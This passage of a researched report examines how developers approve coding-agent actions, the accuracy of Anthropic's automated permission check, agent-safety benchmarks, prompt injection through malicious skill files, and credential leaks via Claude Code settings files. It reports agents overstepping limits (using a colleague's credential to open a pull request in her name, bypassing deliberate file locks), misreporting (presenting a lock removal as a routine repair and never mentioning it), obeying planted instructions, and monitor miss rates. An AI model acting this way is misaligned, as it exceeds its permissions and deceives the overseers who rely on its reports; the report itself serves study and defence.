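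The interviews help explain why. One participant said that reading each request defeats the purpose of a faster tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another approved an action and then watched the agent do something they hadn't expected. Willison, an independent developer who has written about Anthropic's August data, agrees that "confirmation fatigue is real" and that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't make them behave safely.

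In the survey, 61.7 percent of respondents said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56.1 percent said they would never give it root access, meaning full control of the machine. But an agent can normally open a settings file full of passwords in the project folder without a permission request, so the developer has no chance to refuse.

Developers who carefully review an agent's code don't necessarily check its actions carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents about how often they approved seven types of action without close review. Of these users, 64 percent often did so for at least one type, 21 percent for reading secrets or other sensitive files, and 36 percent for using the internet or connected tools. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 percent often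 approved at least one type without close review, compared with 67 percent of the rest, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Reviewing code can miss harmful actions, because a command can copy a password or delete a table without leaving any trace in the code. But developers who inspected diffs, which are line-by-line lists of changes, were less likely to let through access to secrets or customer data, changes to production settings, or destructive commands.

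In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 70 percent of respondents who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who knew of none. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, so it probably isn't just that heavy users hear about more incidents and also approve more. The survey can't show what causes the association, and learning about an incident seems unlikely to make people careless. Still, the result gives a company little reason to expect that a warning email will get its developers to read approval prompts.

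Both surveys recruited partly through social media and professional contacts, so their percentages don't represent developers in general. People also tend to describe themselves as more careful than they are, so the surveys probably undercount developers who skim or approve without a close look.

### Review of finished code

When the agent finishes, a developer usually submits the result as a *pull request*, a set of proposed changes that a colleague can review before they go into the main code. This review comes too late to stop commands the agent has already run, but the reviewer can still block a bad database migration or notice a password in a file before the company releases the code.

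*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of review at one software company, using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026 the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The total number of pull requests had more than tripled, while the number of reviewers had grown by only half, so the load on each reviewer had roughly doubled.

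The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent. Reviews with at least one written comment fell from about 39 to 21 percent of pull requests, while approvals without a comment stayed at around half. Automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 percent. Late in the period, the company also began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval.

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout the study, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of attention for close review and approved the extra pull requests without it, although an approval without comment may also mean that the reviewer read the code and found nothing wrong. Pull requests labelled as AI-written were about as likely to get a human review as others by the same author in the same month.

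He and colleagues found that the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change declined slightly, and that developers weren't disproportionately busy fixing bugs after merging AI-written code. This is decent evidence against a sudden drop in quality. It is weaker evidence about security, because they had no data on incidents, and a leaked password or an overly broad database permission doesn't break anything that would make someone undo the change.

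The company was also unusually keen on AI and set no limit on what developers could spend on the tools. The review figures show a trend at this one firm, with no other firm for comparison, so the study can't establish how much of the decline AI caused. Reviewers elsewhere probably face similar pressure, though. Anthropic says that at its business customers, developers who use the automated permission check produce about 25 percent more pull requests. These developers again chose their own settings, so the check may not explain the difference, but if removing prompts does speed up the work, reviewers will have more code to check.

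The best-known survey figure on review comes from Sonar, which sells code scanning. Its *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026) found that 48 percent of developers always check AI-assisted code before committing it (saving it to the project's history). The survey ran in October 2025 with 1,149 respondents. The headline of Sonar's press release (2026) shortened the finding to "Only 48% Verify It", which leaves out "always".

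That headline overstates the problem. The 48 percent includes only respondents who "completely agree" that they always check. Another 27 percent somewhat agree, so they presumably check most of the time, and only about 14 percent disagree. Sonar has a commercial reason to choose the more alarming reading, because the report ends with a chapter promoting its code scanner, SonarQube. The question also covers all AI-assisted code, and at the time only a quarter of respondents said their team or company used agents regularly.

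### Developers inside companies

Anthropic's August percentages describe Claude Code users in general, with no breakdown of the approval, allow-rule or bypass figures by employer or subscription. The user base extends well beyond professional developers, and a separate Anthropic study of about 400,000 sessions looked in part at whether people without formal coding experience can direct the agent successfully. The percentages give a student using bypass mode on an empty laptop the same weight as an engineer whose laptop can reach a bank's customer records.

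Company developers might check more than the average user. Employers can forbid bypass mode through managed settings, and 30.8 percent of respondents in a survey by Salerno and colleagues said they were more careful at work than on personal projects.

Company developers might also check less. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, the 65 people who worked on safety-critical systems reported approving six of the seven types of action without close review more often than the others did. Deadlines may contribute to this. James Andersen, an industry analyst, says in TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* that some of his clients complain of "lazy engineering", in which developers under pressure to deliver give the AI too much freedom. Managed settings may also not apply to everyone, since 35 percent of developers in Sonar's survey used AI coding tools through personal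 accounts.

Anthropic has reported figures from its own employees and from Gusto, a payroll software company it chose to feature as a customer. Gusto adopted the automated check because constant prompts were pushing its engineers towards bypass mode. Since mid-May, about 10 percent of its sessions had included at least one action that the check refused, but this figure doesn't separate dangerous actions from false alarms. Anthropic employees intervened an average of 5.4 times per Claude Code session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December. Over the same period, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, so employees may have intervened less because it needed less help, rather than because they had stopped paying attention.

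The study by He and colleagues is independent and uses company records of pull requests, but not of permission prompts. No one appears to have published an approval rate for those prompts among developers whose machines can reach production systems. A company that keeps agent logs could calculate its own rate, but only 20 percent of respondents in the survey by Wu and colleagues said they log or audit what their agents do.

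## Controlled experiments on stopping dangerous actions

Usage logs can't show how many dangerous commands developers approve, so Anthropic paid for an experiment that showed people a command the researchers knew was dangerous. Anthropic published the results in its August 2026 post.

### People at the permission prompt

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving the command did no damage.

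The testers refused 143 of 1,053 commands (13.6 percent), while the automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89 percent). Anthropic also counted how often the two disagreed, and the other figures in this table come from subtracting these counts.

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The check alone would let through 116 commands, or 11 percent. Requiring the tester's approval as well would have reduced that only to 110. The testers refused about 15 percent of the commands that the check caught, but only six, or 5 percent, of those it missed. People and the check may therefore struggle with the same commands, although six refusals are too few to be sure. Developers might also read prompts more closely than the testers did if the check left them only a handful a day.

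The testers refused about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The later rate is barely above the roughly 3 percent of all prompts that Claude Code's real users refuse. Fatigue is the obvious explanation for the decline, but if hasty testers worked through more prompts, part of it comes from their making up more of the late-session group. Anthropic doesn't report how many testers got past 50 prompts or whether the vendor chose the moment of the swap at random.

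The testers had less at stake than developers at work. None of them risked losing their own files or their employer's customer records, so approving a deletion in a disposable workspace wasn't obviously careless. But people who know they are being evaluated tend to be more careful. The lower stakes probably mattered more, which would mean the testers did worse than developers would on a real project.

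The swap may also have made the test easier for the check, which compares each action with what the user asked for. A dangerous command unrelated to the task easily fails that comparison. In real work, dangerous commands often arise from the task itself, as the production migration did at the online shop, and the check does worse on these.

Anthropic sells the product that performed best in the comparison. Anthropic's post doesn't list the commands or report how often the testers refused harmless ones, so outsiders can't check how clear the danger was.

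Even so, if developers at work caught three times the testers' 13.6 percent of dangerous commands, they would still approve about 59 percent, more than five times the share that the check let through. The exact figure of 13.6 percent is less reliable than the broader finding that people in the middle of other work miss most dangerous commands.

### Whether agents stop themselves

The developer and the check can refuse a dangerous action only after the agent proposes it. They matter less if the agent asks or declines instead. Researchers published several tests of this in 2026.

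*SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 716 tasks, each set in a small software project inside a disposable container. Some projects contained an attacker's instructions. In others, the request was legitimate, but the model could fulfil it with a risky shortcut, such as resetting a whole database when a targeted migration would do. In a third group, the project's own files contained a warning that showed the request was unsafe to carry out as worded.

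Qu and colleagues, whose folder-tidying test appeared earlier, tested four agent products with approvals turned off. They made harmless requests in 500 scenarios, for a total of about 7,500 runs. *SNARE* (2026) builds on that work with 10,000 runs and a method that searches for scenarios where the agents are likely to fail. Both papers have an author at Quantstamp, which sells security audits.

Lim and Neo (2026) ran a more realistic test in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*. They took 100 real Claude Code sessions from public projects, cut each one partway through and had three other models continue it. A separate model played the developer, made up the commands' output and steered each session towards one of three situations. In the first, the agent's own login fails while a colleague's credential is in a nearby file. In the second, the file that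 the agent needs to edit is locked. In the third, the developer asks questions but never requests a change.

| Test | Situation | Agents or models | Runs in which the agent overstepped or did harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Risky shortcut, no attacker | 13 models | 60.2% to 75.9% |
| Hu and colleagues | Warning in the project's files | 13 models | 63.1% to 91.9% |
| Qu and colleagues | Harmless request | Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI | 5.4% to 27.7% |
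| Qu and colleagues | Harmless request | OpenHands | 0.2% to 4.5% |
| *SNARE* | Harmless request, scenarios chosen to trip agents | 20 agent–model pairs | 19.5% on average |
| Lim and Neo | Colleague's credential nearby | 3 models | 1% to 6% |
| Lim and Neo | Locked file in the way | 3 models | 87% to 94% |
| Lim and Neo | Questions only | 3 models | 6% to 31% |

Rates range from 0.2 to 94 percent, so no single number describes how often coding agents overstep. Hu and colleagues exclude runs in which the model made no progress, which makes their percentages higher than if they counted every run.

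Models in *SABER* rarely refused outright. Claude Opus 4.6, which had the lowest rate of harm, still did harm in about 47 percent of all its runs, including the unsuccessful ones. It finished the task safely in 31 percent and made a justified refusal in just under 8 percent. In another 4 percent or so, it recognized the danger only after the harm was done. No other model made justified refusals in more than 4 percent of its runs.

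The refusal figures somewhat understate the agents' caution. When a task could be done safely, Hu and colleagues counted a refusal as a failure to do the job, alongside runs in which the model got stuck. This prevents a model from scoring well by refusing everything. But at a company, an agent that asks "should I really reset this database?" still gives someone a chance to say no, even if a less destructive command was available. For Opus 4.6, stuck runs and unnecessary refusals together made up 14.5 percent.

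The models caused harm even without planted instructions. The average rate across the 13 models was 68.3 percent when the request was legitimate and nobody had tampered with the project, almost the same as the 70.1 percent in projects with planted instructions. The average rose to 82.5 percent in projects whose own files indicated that the request was unsafe.

#### What changes the rate

Some of the differences come from the program around the model. Qu and colleagues ran the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, in four agent products. It overstepped in 1.1 percent of runs in OpenHands, which tends to stop and ask before it continues, and in up to 27.7 percent in the other three, which mostly go ahead.

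The model also mattered, by as much as 15.9 percentage points within one product. However, a company that picks its agent by the model's name overlooks the larger effect. The benchmark does not penalize an agent for stopping to ask, but at a company a developer then has to answer, and the 1,053 testers approved the dangerous command 86 percent of the time.

Written rules also help. Lim and Neo repeated the locked-file test with a line in the project's instructions that prohibited agents from editing read-only files or changing their permissions. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which had got around the lock in roughly nine runs out of ten, stopped doing so entirely. Many of the original bypasses were therefore probably misunderstandings, since a locked file can look like a mistake that needs fixing. Kimi K3 still got around the lock in 13 of 100 runs. In one of those runs, its reasoning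 included the rule, described as a hard constraint, and then the conclusion "I need to work around it".

Qu and colleagues found the same effect by removing the statement of what the agent was allowed to do, instead of adding one. The rate rose in other products as well as Claude Code. On every model they compared across products, the increase was 12 to 17 percentage points. Written limits apparently work on most models, but the Kimi result shows that a company can't rely on them to stop an agent.

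#### Credentials within reach

The low rate for a colleague's credentials, 1 to 6 percent, understates the risk because it includes runs in which the agent never ran a command that would have revealed the credential. Lim and Neo don't report how often an agent used the credential after finding it, but that share must be higher.

In one run, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that "switching accounts might be risky", but it still switched to the colleague's account and opened a pull request under her name. When the simulated developer objected and asked whether the agent could close the request, it used her account again to do so.

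A developer who is paying attention may not recognize the problem either. In a locked-file run, GPT-5.6 Terra found that somebody had locked the file on purpose. It then removed the lock and announced each step as a routine permissions repair, which is all that anyone skimming the log would have seen. It never mentioned afterwards that the file was unlocked.

On a data-migration task in *SNARE*, which involved no attack, all four of the agent–model pairs in the paper's example leaked production credentials.

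#### How far the benchmarks reach

None of these rates can be applied to ordinary work. The researchers built every task so that something could go wrong, but most requests to a coding agent give it little chance to do serious damage. Hu and colleagues also acknowledge that their containers lack much of a company's environment, including cloud permissions, shared accounts and enterprise controls. Some of their harmful runs would have failed with an error if a production database had rejected the agent's login.

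The tested models also go out of date quickly. *SABER* includes Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but by the summer Anthropic was testing Opus 5. Newer models may do better, but in *SABER* DeepSeek-V3.2 did harm in 79.6 percent of effective runs, compared with 72.4 percent for the older DeepSeek-V3. The newer model failed at far fewer tasks, which gave it more chances to do harm.

The results hold up under different testing conditions. Hu and colleagues reran 100 tasks with three different programs driving the models, and the average rate of harm stayed between 68 and 71 percent. Lim and Neo used a language model to judge their runs, and a person rechecked a sample. In the credential and locked-file tests, the person agreed with the model in every case they could decide. In the questions-only test, they agreed on only 7 of 10 cases, and the three disputed edits had changed comments or documents, not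 working code. The higher rates in that test may therefore include some fairly harmless edits.

### Errors of the automated permission check

An automated check can mistakenly let a dangerous action through, or block a harmless one and slow down the work. Anthropic measured both kinds of error in March 2026, when it first explained how the check in Claude Code works.

The check has two stages. A fast filter allows or flags each action. Only flagged actions go to the second stage, where the model reasons about the action before deciding whether to block it. On 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees, the fast filter alone would have blocked 8.5 percent, enough to make the tool very frustrating to use. Adding the second stage cut that to 0.4 percent.

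That convenience reduced safety somewhat. Anthropic had also collected 52 real overeager actions that employees had refused at the time or somebody had flagged later. The fast filter missed 6.6 percent of them, and the full check missed 17 percent, or about nine. Because the sample is small, the full check's true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. The sample excludes dangerous actions that no one at Anthropic noticed, and the check might do worse on those.

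In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check correctly classified the action as dangerous but treated something the user had said as permission, without establishing whether it covered the damage the action could do. For instance, a developer who writes "clean up the PR" has asked for a tidier pull request but hasn't agreed to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the check's instructions but found no wording whose benefits outweighed its side effects.

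The check's 89 percent figure in the tester study probably overstates how well it handles overeager actions, because nobody in that study had said anything that could pass for permission to run the planted command. As a dangerous action more closely resembles the request, the check has to infer more about what the developer meant, and it gets this wrong more often.

By design, the check sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages. The agent therefore can't persuade it to approve an action, and an attacker can't influence it through text on a web page. But the check also can't tell whether the agent found the number of a job it wants to cancel through a reliable search or guessed it.

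Claude Code doesn't run the check when the agent reads files or edits those in the project folder. At the online shop, the check would not have covered the step where the agent opened the settings file and found the production password. It could first have blocked the agent when the agent used the password to run the migration. Anthropic designed the check to block agents that hunt for credentials after a failed login, but does not report a separate miss rate for this.

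The check missed 5.7 percent of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, later worked with Anthropic for two weeks, inserting synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the check, its miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12 to 7 percent. Anthropic never had access to some of these attacks, which makes it less likely that the company merely patched the examples it was shown. The strengthened check caught about half of the held-out attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2 percent of those it had previously caught. Anthropic hasn't published a repeat of the test on the 52 real actions, so it is unclear whether the 17 percent miss rate on those has also fallen.

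#### An independent test

The least favorable result for the check comes from outside Anthropic. In *Ajar*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested five systems that decide whether an agent's action may run, including Claude Code's. They used 97 ordinary office tasks, such as updating a rent payment after the landlord announces an increase. For each task, they asked each system to judge actions that the task didn't need, such as changing a different payment, and recorded which ones it would allow.

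Each unneeded action was weighted by the harm it could do. Reading the wrong file counted as 1, while an irreversible action that affected other people or moved money counted as 27. By this measure, Claude Code's check allowed 30 percent of the unneeded actions, and the other four systems allowed between 8 and 13 percent. A simple list of permitted tools, with no limits on how the agent uses them, would have allowed 36 percent.

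Of the five systems, Claude Code's check also interfered least with legitimate work. It refused between 4 and 8 of the 316 actions that the tasks allowed, or 1.3 to 2.5 percent, while the other systems refused 5 to 40 percent. The agent completed 89.0 percent of tasks with the check and 92.4 percent without it. Two of the other systems lowered the completion rate by more than 20 percentage points in at least one version of the test. Anthropic seems to have accepted looser limits in exchange for a check that developers will leave switched on.

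The 30 percent figure comes from tasks involving banking, travel, messages and office work, so it isn't a miss rate for dangerous coding commands. The definition of an unneeded action is also strict. Checking the account balance during the rent task counts as one, though it adds little to the weighted score. Sharma and colleagues also had to make the agent propose each action artificially, and they could score only the actions it agreed to propose. But unlike Anthropic's figures, the test measures how much access the check would leave open if an agent tried to use that access.

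### Instructions planted by an attacker

An attacker can deliver a prompt injection through a *skill file*, which is a set of written instructions, sometimes with scripts. An agent loads the file to learn a particular job, such as setting up a test environment. Developers download these files from public collections or copy them from colleagues.

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents*, tested 2,826 harmful skill files in a controlled environment. They chose Google's Gemini CLI and Alibaba's Qwen Code because Transurban, a toll-road company where two of the researchers work, makes both agents available to its staff. The agents completed 5,629 runs in total. Gemini CLI tried to run the harmful command in 95.5 to 96.1 percent of its runs and Qwen Code in 71.6 to 74.0 percent, depending on which of two methods was used to score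 them.

The agents explicitly recognized a danger in only 1.99 percent of runs. When an attack failed, the agent had usually overlooked the harmful instruction or mentioned it without acting on it. In about a tenth of the failed attacks on Qwen Code, the agent declined the step because it was unrelated to the task. Declining unrelated steps may be more useful than spotting malice, because the agent doesn't need to know what an attack looks like.

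The two agents differed most on commands that send data out, which Gemini CLI attempted in 95.5 percent of runs and Qwen Code in 38.5 percent. The Gemini CLI figure is more reliable because the three language models that judged the runs agreed moderately well about Gemini CLI but no better than chance about Qwen Code. The final scores for both agents still fell within the range set by human reviewers.

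These percentages apply after a developer has installed a malicious file, so they don't show how often developers do that. They also count attempted commands, which may not succeed. For example, a sandbox that blocked unknown addresses could have stopped stolen credentials from leaving the machine. The study does show that a company shouldn't count on either agent to notice a malicious file.

#### The 720-attempt evaluation

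The evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, produced very different results. It ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each, or 720 attempts against each setup. A successful attack would have led to harm such as stolen data or financial fraud. The table gives Anthropic's published results.

| Agent and setting | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
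| Claude Code with automated check (Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) | 0% |
| Claude Code in bypass mode (average of Anthropic's latest models) | 0.09% |
| Codex with automated check (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 5.83% |
| Codex with full access and no check (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 19.03% |

The Claude models resisted nearly all the attacks without the automated check. If the bypass average covers the same three models, 0.09 percent is about two successes in 2,160 attempts, so the check could have prevented at most those two. The evaluation is therefore good evidence that the models resist these attacks, but it provides very little evidence about the check. In Codex, more attacks got past the model, and the check cut successes from about 137 to 42.

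None of the 720 attempts succeeded, but they consisted of ten tries at each of 72 scenarios, and repeated tries at the same scenario aren't independent tests. Zero successes across 72 scenarios is statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4 percent on similar ones. Trajectory Labs had optimized the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. This could have made them more dangerous to its successors than to OpenAI's model, or less dangerous if Anthropic had learned from Opus 4.7's weaknesses. Anthropic did not see the scenarios in advance.

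The tests also used a browser connection built by Trajectory Labs, which lacked the safeguards in either company's own browser extension. Anthropic describes the results as measuring the models, not the full products. The evaluation used Codex as it stood on 17 July. Anthropic adds that OpenAI released a new version of its check, Auto-review, the week before publication, which could change the Codex figures.

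Near-perfect scores on earlier tests didn't carry over to new ones. Hu and colleagues ran Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on two existing prompt-injection benchmarks, and no attack succeeded against either model. In *SABER*, which placed the instructions in locations such as build files and source code, Opus 4.6 did harm in 43.7 percent of effective runs and GPT-5.4 in 64.0 percent. The Trajectory Labs evaluation tested newer models and recorded no successful web-based attacks, but that result doesn't establish how those models would handle malicious instructions in a build file.

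### The arithmetic for 200,000 developers

Consider a company, or a group of companies, with 200,000 developers who each run five agent sessions a week. That makes one million sessions. Suppose that one session in 10,000 produces one clearly dangerous command:

200,000 × 5 × 1/10,000 = 100 dangerous commands a week.

About 86 of these dangerous actions get through each week if developers approve them at the same rate as Anthropic's testers, compared with about 11 if the automated check is used instead. The one-in-10,000 rate is an assumption, so the table also shows results for rates ten times lower and higher.

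| Assumed rate of dangerous commands | Commands a week | Pass human approval | Pass the automated check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 sessions | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| 1 in 10,000 sessions | 100 | 86 | 11 |
| 1 in 1,000 sessions | 1,000 | 864 | 110 |

The check lets through about an eighth as many commands as people do, whatever the base rate. But the base rate determines whether a company faces one such command a week or more than a hundred. The benchmarks can't supply that rate, because they measure what an agent does when it faces a trap, not how often ordinary work contains one. The rate would reach one in 10,000 if one session in 500 combined a failed login with a colleague's credential nearby, and the agent used that credential one time in 20. The one in 20 is within the range that Lim and Neo measured, but the one in 500 is a guess.

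The human figure is probably a little low for a company whose developers can switch off their prompts. If a quarter of sessions run in bypass mode, as they do among Claude Code users generally, about 90 of the 100 commands get through. If every developer is as tired as the testers were after 50 prompts, 95 get through. More attentive developers would stop more, but even if they caught half, 50 commands a week would get through.

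The figure for the check could easily be too low as well. At the 17 percent miss rate for real overeager actions, 17 commands get through instead of 11. Repeated attempts could add more, because Claude Code looks for another way to do the task after a refusal. The alternative is usually safer, but an agent that tried three equally dangerous commands in a row, each with an independent 11 percent chance of passing, would get at least one through about 30 percent of the time. After three refusals in a row, Claude Code goes back to asking the developer.

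The settings determine which column applies. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by 12 November the automated check was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan. Sessions that scripts start without a person present and sessions under the settings for American health data still begin in manual mode.

A hundred clearly dangerous commands a week would be hard to find afterwards. At Gusto's refusal rate of about one session in ten, a million sessions would include 100,000 with a refusal, and the check would stop 89 of the clearly dangerous commands. Some of the other refusals would also be justified, but a security team reviewing every session with a refusal would have to read more than a thousand for each command of the kind the testers saw.

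The 11 commands that pass the check won't necessarily cause damage, because a sandbox or the database may still stop them. But they may be spread unevenly from week to week, because all the developers share the same check, and a type of command that it misclassifies for one developer will probably get past it for others.

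## Scans for credentials and internal data exposed in public

A developer can expose a password by approving a harmless command that contains it, because Claude Code may save the whole command in a file that later ends up on the internet. Several security firms have searched public code for such leaks. Unlike the experiments, their scans find credentials that real developers exposed. The scans find them mostly in code that individuals published, so they are weaker evidence about companies.

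### How one approval publishes a password

Suppose the developer at the online shop asks how many orders the database holds. The agent already has the database password, either from a settings file or because the developer pasted it into the chat, and it proposes this command:

`PGPASSWORD=blue-kettle-42 psql -h db.shop.example -c "SELECT count(*) FROM orders"`

The command only counts rows, so even a careful developer has little reason to refuse it. She picks "Yes, and don't ask again", as many Claude Code users do. Claude Code then adds an allow rule to `.claude/settings.local.json` in the project folder. If the rule records the exact command instead of a pattern, it saves the password in the command as plain text, according to iTnews' *"Don't ask again" in Anthropic's Claude Code leaks developer secrets*. The security firm Apiiro reproduced this with two current Claude models and attributes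 it to the Claude Code program rather than the model.

Such a rule helps the developer very little because it covers only one exact command. Querying a different table brings up a new prompt and may save the password again. *37 Credentials in a JSON File I Thought Was Just Config* (2026) describes how one developer's credentials accumulated this way in a file that also synced between machines.

Claude Code's settings file is supposed to stay private. Most developers record versions of their code with git, a program that stores a project and its history in a *repository*. When Claude Code creates the settings file, it adds the file to a list of files that git should ignore on that developer's machine. But the list isn't copied with the project. According to Apiiro's report, quoted in Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub*, the safeguard fails if the folder becomes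 a repository only later, if someone copies the project to another machine, or if someone has already committed the file.

So if the shop's developer moves the project to a new laptop and the settings file moves with it, git on that laptop treats it like any other file. She tells the agent to commit everything and upload it to GitHub, the largest code-sharing site. If the repository is public, anyone can read the password.

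The developer saw a prompt at the start of this sequence about whether the command could run, but none about storing the password. Whoever commits the file later may not know that it contains one. Agents often take part in the commit too. Apiiro traced 1,105 repositories with an exposed credential, and in 539 of them a commit that listed Claude as co-author had changed the settings file. Some of those commits may have changed a different line, so this doesn't prove that the agent published the credential in every case.

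### What Apiiro found

Apiiro searched public GitHub repositories from 1 to 3 November 2026. News reports give different totals because Apiiro counted files, repositories and credentials separately, and then widened the search. Reed (2026) sets out the counts most clearly in *SecBlog Weekly 011*.

| What Apiiro searched | Where it found them | Distinct credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Current public copies of the settings file (104,185 files in 103,617 repositories) | 1,122 files | 1,379 |
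| The same, plus older versions, settings files that teams share on purpose, and saved agent transcripts | 1,994 repositories | 2,539 |

The wider search therefore added 1,160 credentials. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) reports 1,122 secrets, but that is the number of files. Apiiro traced 1,105 repositories, slightly fewer than the number of files, probably because some repositories hold more than one copy.

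Only 1.1 percent of the public settings files contained a credential, but those credentials were often powerful. More than a third of the 1,379 found gave direct access to a database, including 379 database passwords and 122 service-role keys for the database host Supabase. Apiiro also found 23 keys to Amazon's cloud and 43 logins for public servers, some of them for the root account, which has full control of the server.

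Most of the files belonged to individual developers. Apiiro counted 63 organizations among the owners, ranging from student groups to established software vendors. One, a database vendor, had exposed a key for managing its own cloud service. Another had exposed the owner password for the database of a medical-records app.

Apiiro counted a credential as real if an AI reviewer accepted it and it was either in the format of a known provider's key or a password next to a public server address. Apiiro didn't try to log in with any of the credentials, which would have been hard to justify legally, so the count probably includes some that had expired. One organization that Apiiro notified confirmed that its key had worked.

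Companies often rely on scanners that search code for credentials, but these missed many of the 1,122 files. Gitleaks flagged 564, TruffleHog flagged 643, and neither flagged 215, which means both flagged only 300. The scanners mainly look for recognizable formats, such as a provider's prefix followed by a long random string. They can miss a password like `blue-kettle-42` in the middle of a command because it looks like ordinary text.

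Even security researchers had missed that the file can contain sensitive data. UpGuard, which sells security monitoring, analyzed 18,470 public copies to learn which permissions developers grant, and wrote that such files "do not contain credentials or other inherently sensitive data".

The file also reaches the public through npm, the registry from which JavaScript developers download shared code. In April 2026 the security firm Lakera looked for it in about 46,500 npm packages. According to TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026), 428 packages contained the file, and 33 files in 30 of those packages held credentials. That is about one file in 13, a much higher rate than on GitHub, although the two firms may have defined credentials differently.

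### Anthropic's response and the dispute over the cause

Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code at Anthropic, replied on Hacker News to Apiiro's findings. He wrote that Claude Code had never removed credentials from saved commands, since good tools for that already exist, but that his team was "looking into what we can do to prevent this". The team planned to try basic credential scanning, among other things.

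Cherny also recommended using the automated permission check instead of allow rules. This should help, because a developer who sees fewer prompts will save fewer rules. But the check sometimes asks the developer to approve a sensitive command. A reader pointed out that she could then click "don't ask again" as before, and Cherny agreed.

Claude Code users had been reporting the problem publicly since August 2025. Reed, citing another news site, writes that Apiiro said Anthropic answered none of four earlier reports, three of which closed automatically.

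Cherny countered that people must have created the exposed files by hand and committed them, because when Claude Code creates the file, it tells git to ignore it. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked credentials, published evidence against this on 9 November. Infobae's *El asistente de programación de Anthropic dejó contraseñas y claves* (2026) reports that GitGuardian examined about 3,000 occurrences and found every credential in a rule with exactly the form that the permission prompt writes.

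That is strong evidence that Claude Code wrote the rules, but weaker evidence of who created the file or why git didn't ignore it. A person could have created the file first, for instance by copying a project, and Claude Code could have added the passwords later. Cherny would then be right about the file and GitGuardian about its contents. The distinction hardly matters to a company, because the passwords are public either way.

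GitGuardian's total is also far higher than Apiiro's, at 31,088 distinct credentials in 23,276 repositories. Of those credentials, 5,343, or about 17 percent, worked when GitGuardian found them. Apiiro mainly counted what was still public in early November, whereas GitGuardian counted everything developers had uploaded since January 2025, including files they later deleted. GitGuardian's figure is the better measure of how many credentials have been exposed, since anyone could have copied a credential while it was public.

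New leaks fell from 12,535 in April 2026 to 959 in October. GitGuardian says it doesn't know why. The automated check became the default for some users in August, which may explain part of the fall, but the monthly figures alone aren't enough to confirm that.

The owner of an exposed credential has to replace it, because deleting the file that contains it leaves old versions in the repository's history. Apiiro also found 211 public duplicates of affected projects, and GitGuardian found one access token in 559 versions of a single downloadable software image. Apiiro advises replacing the credential before cleaning up the files.

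### Credentials in code that agents helped write

Settings files account for a very small part of all leaked credentials. Help Net Security's *29 million leaked secrets in 2025* reports that GitGuardian found 28,649,024 new leaked credentials in public GitHub commits during 2025, 34 percent more than the year before. GitGuardian's count for the Claude Code settings file, which covers a longer period, equals about 0.1 percent of that total.

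Most of the leaks are in ordinary code, where a developer or an agent has written a key directly into a program. GitGuardian found that about 3.2 percent of commits listing Claude Code as co-author leaked a credential, compared with 1.5 percent of public commits in general, according to *Secret Sprawl 2026*, an article by AI CERTs, a company that sells AI training.

The obvious explanation is that the agent writes keys into code more often than people do. A language model asked to connect to a payment service may well put the key directly in the code, because that is the shortest version that runs. If this is the main cause, any company that adopts the agent should expect more leaks.

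The developers may differ too. TechRadar's *Over 29 million secrets were leaked on GitHub in 2025* blames inexperienced people who build software with AI for the leaks. Someone who has never heard of secrets managers, which store passwords outside the code, would probably leak keys with or without an agent. But they would publish far less code without its help, so the agent could still increase the number of leaks without making any developer more careless.

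The kind of project probably also matters. A new app that connects to a language model, a search service and a database needs at least three credentials, while a fix to an old program usually needs no new ones. If people use Claude Code more for new apps, its commits will leak more credentials even if it handles each one as well as a person would. GitGuardian's data fits this explanation, since 12 of the 15 fastest-growing types of leaked credential were for AI services. Help Net Security argues that the doubling reflects how fast developers now build and connect things, rather than one assistant being "uniquely careless".

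The higher rate may simply reflect larger commits, since it is measured per commit and an agent may put more code into each one than a person does. If Claude Code's commits were twice as long on average, the same number of leaks per line would produce about twice as many leaks per commit.

The comparison also relies on the co-author line to identify agent-written commits. If a developer removes that line, or uses an agent that doesn't add one, the commit counts towards the baseline. The baseline therefore includes some agent-written code, which could make the difference between agents and people look smaller than it is.

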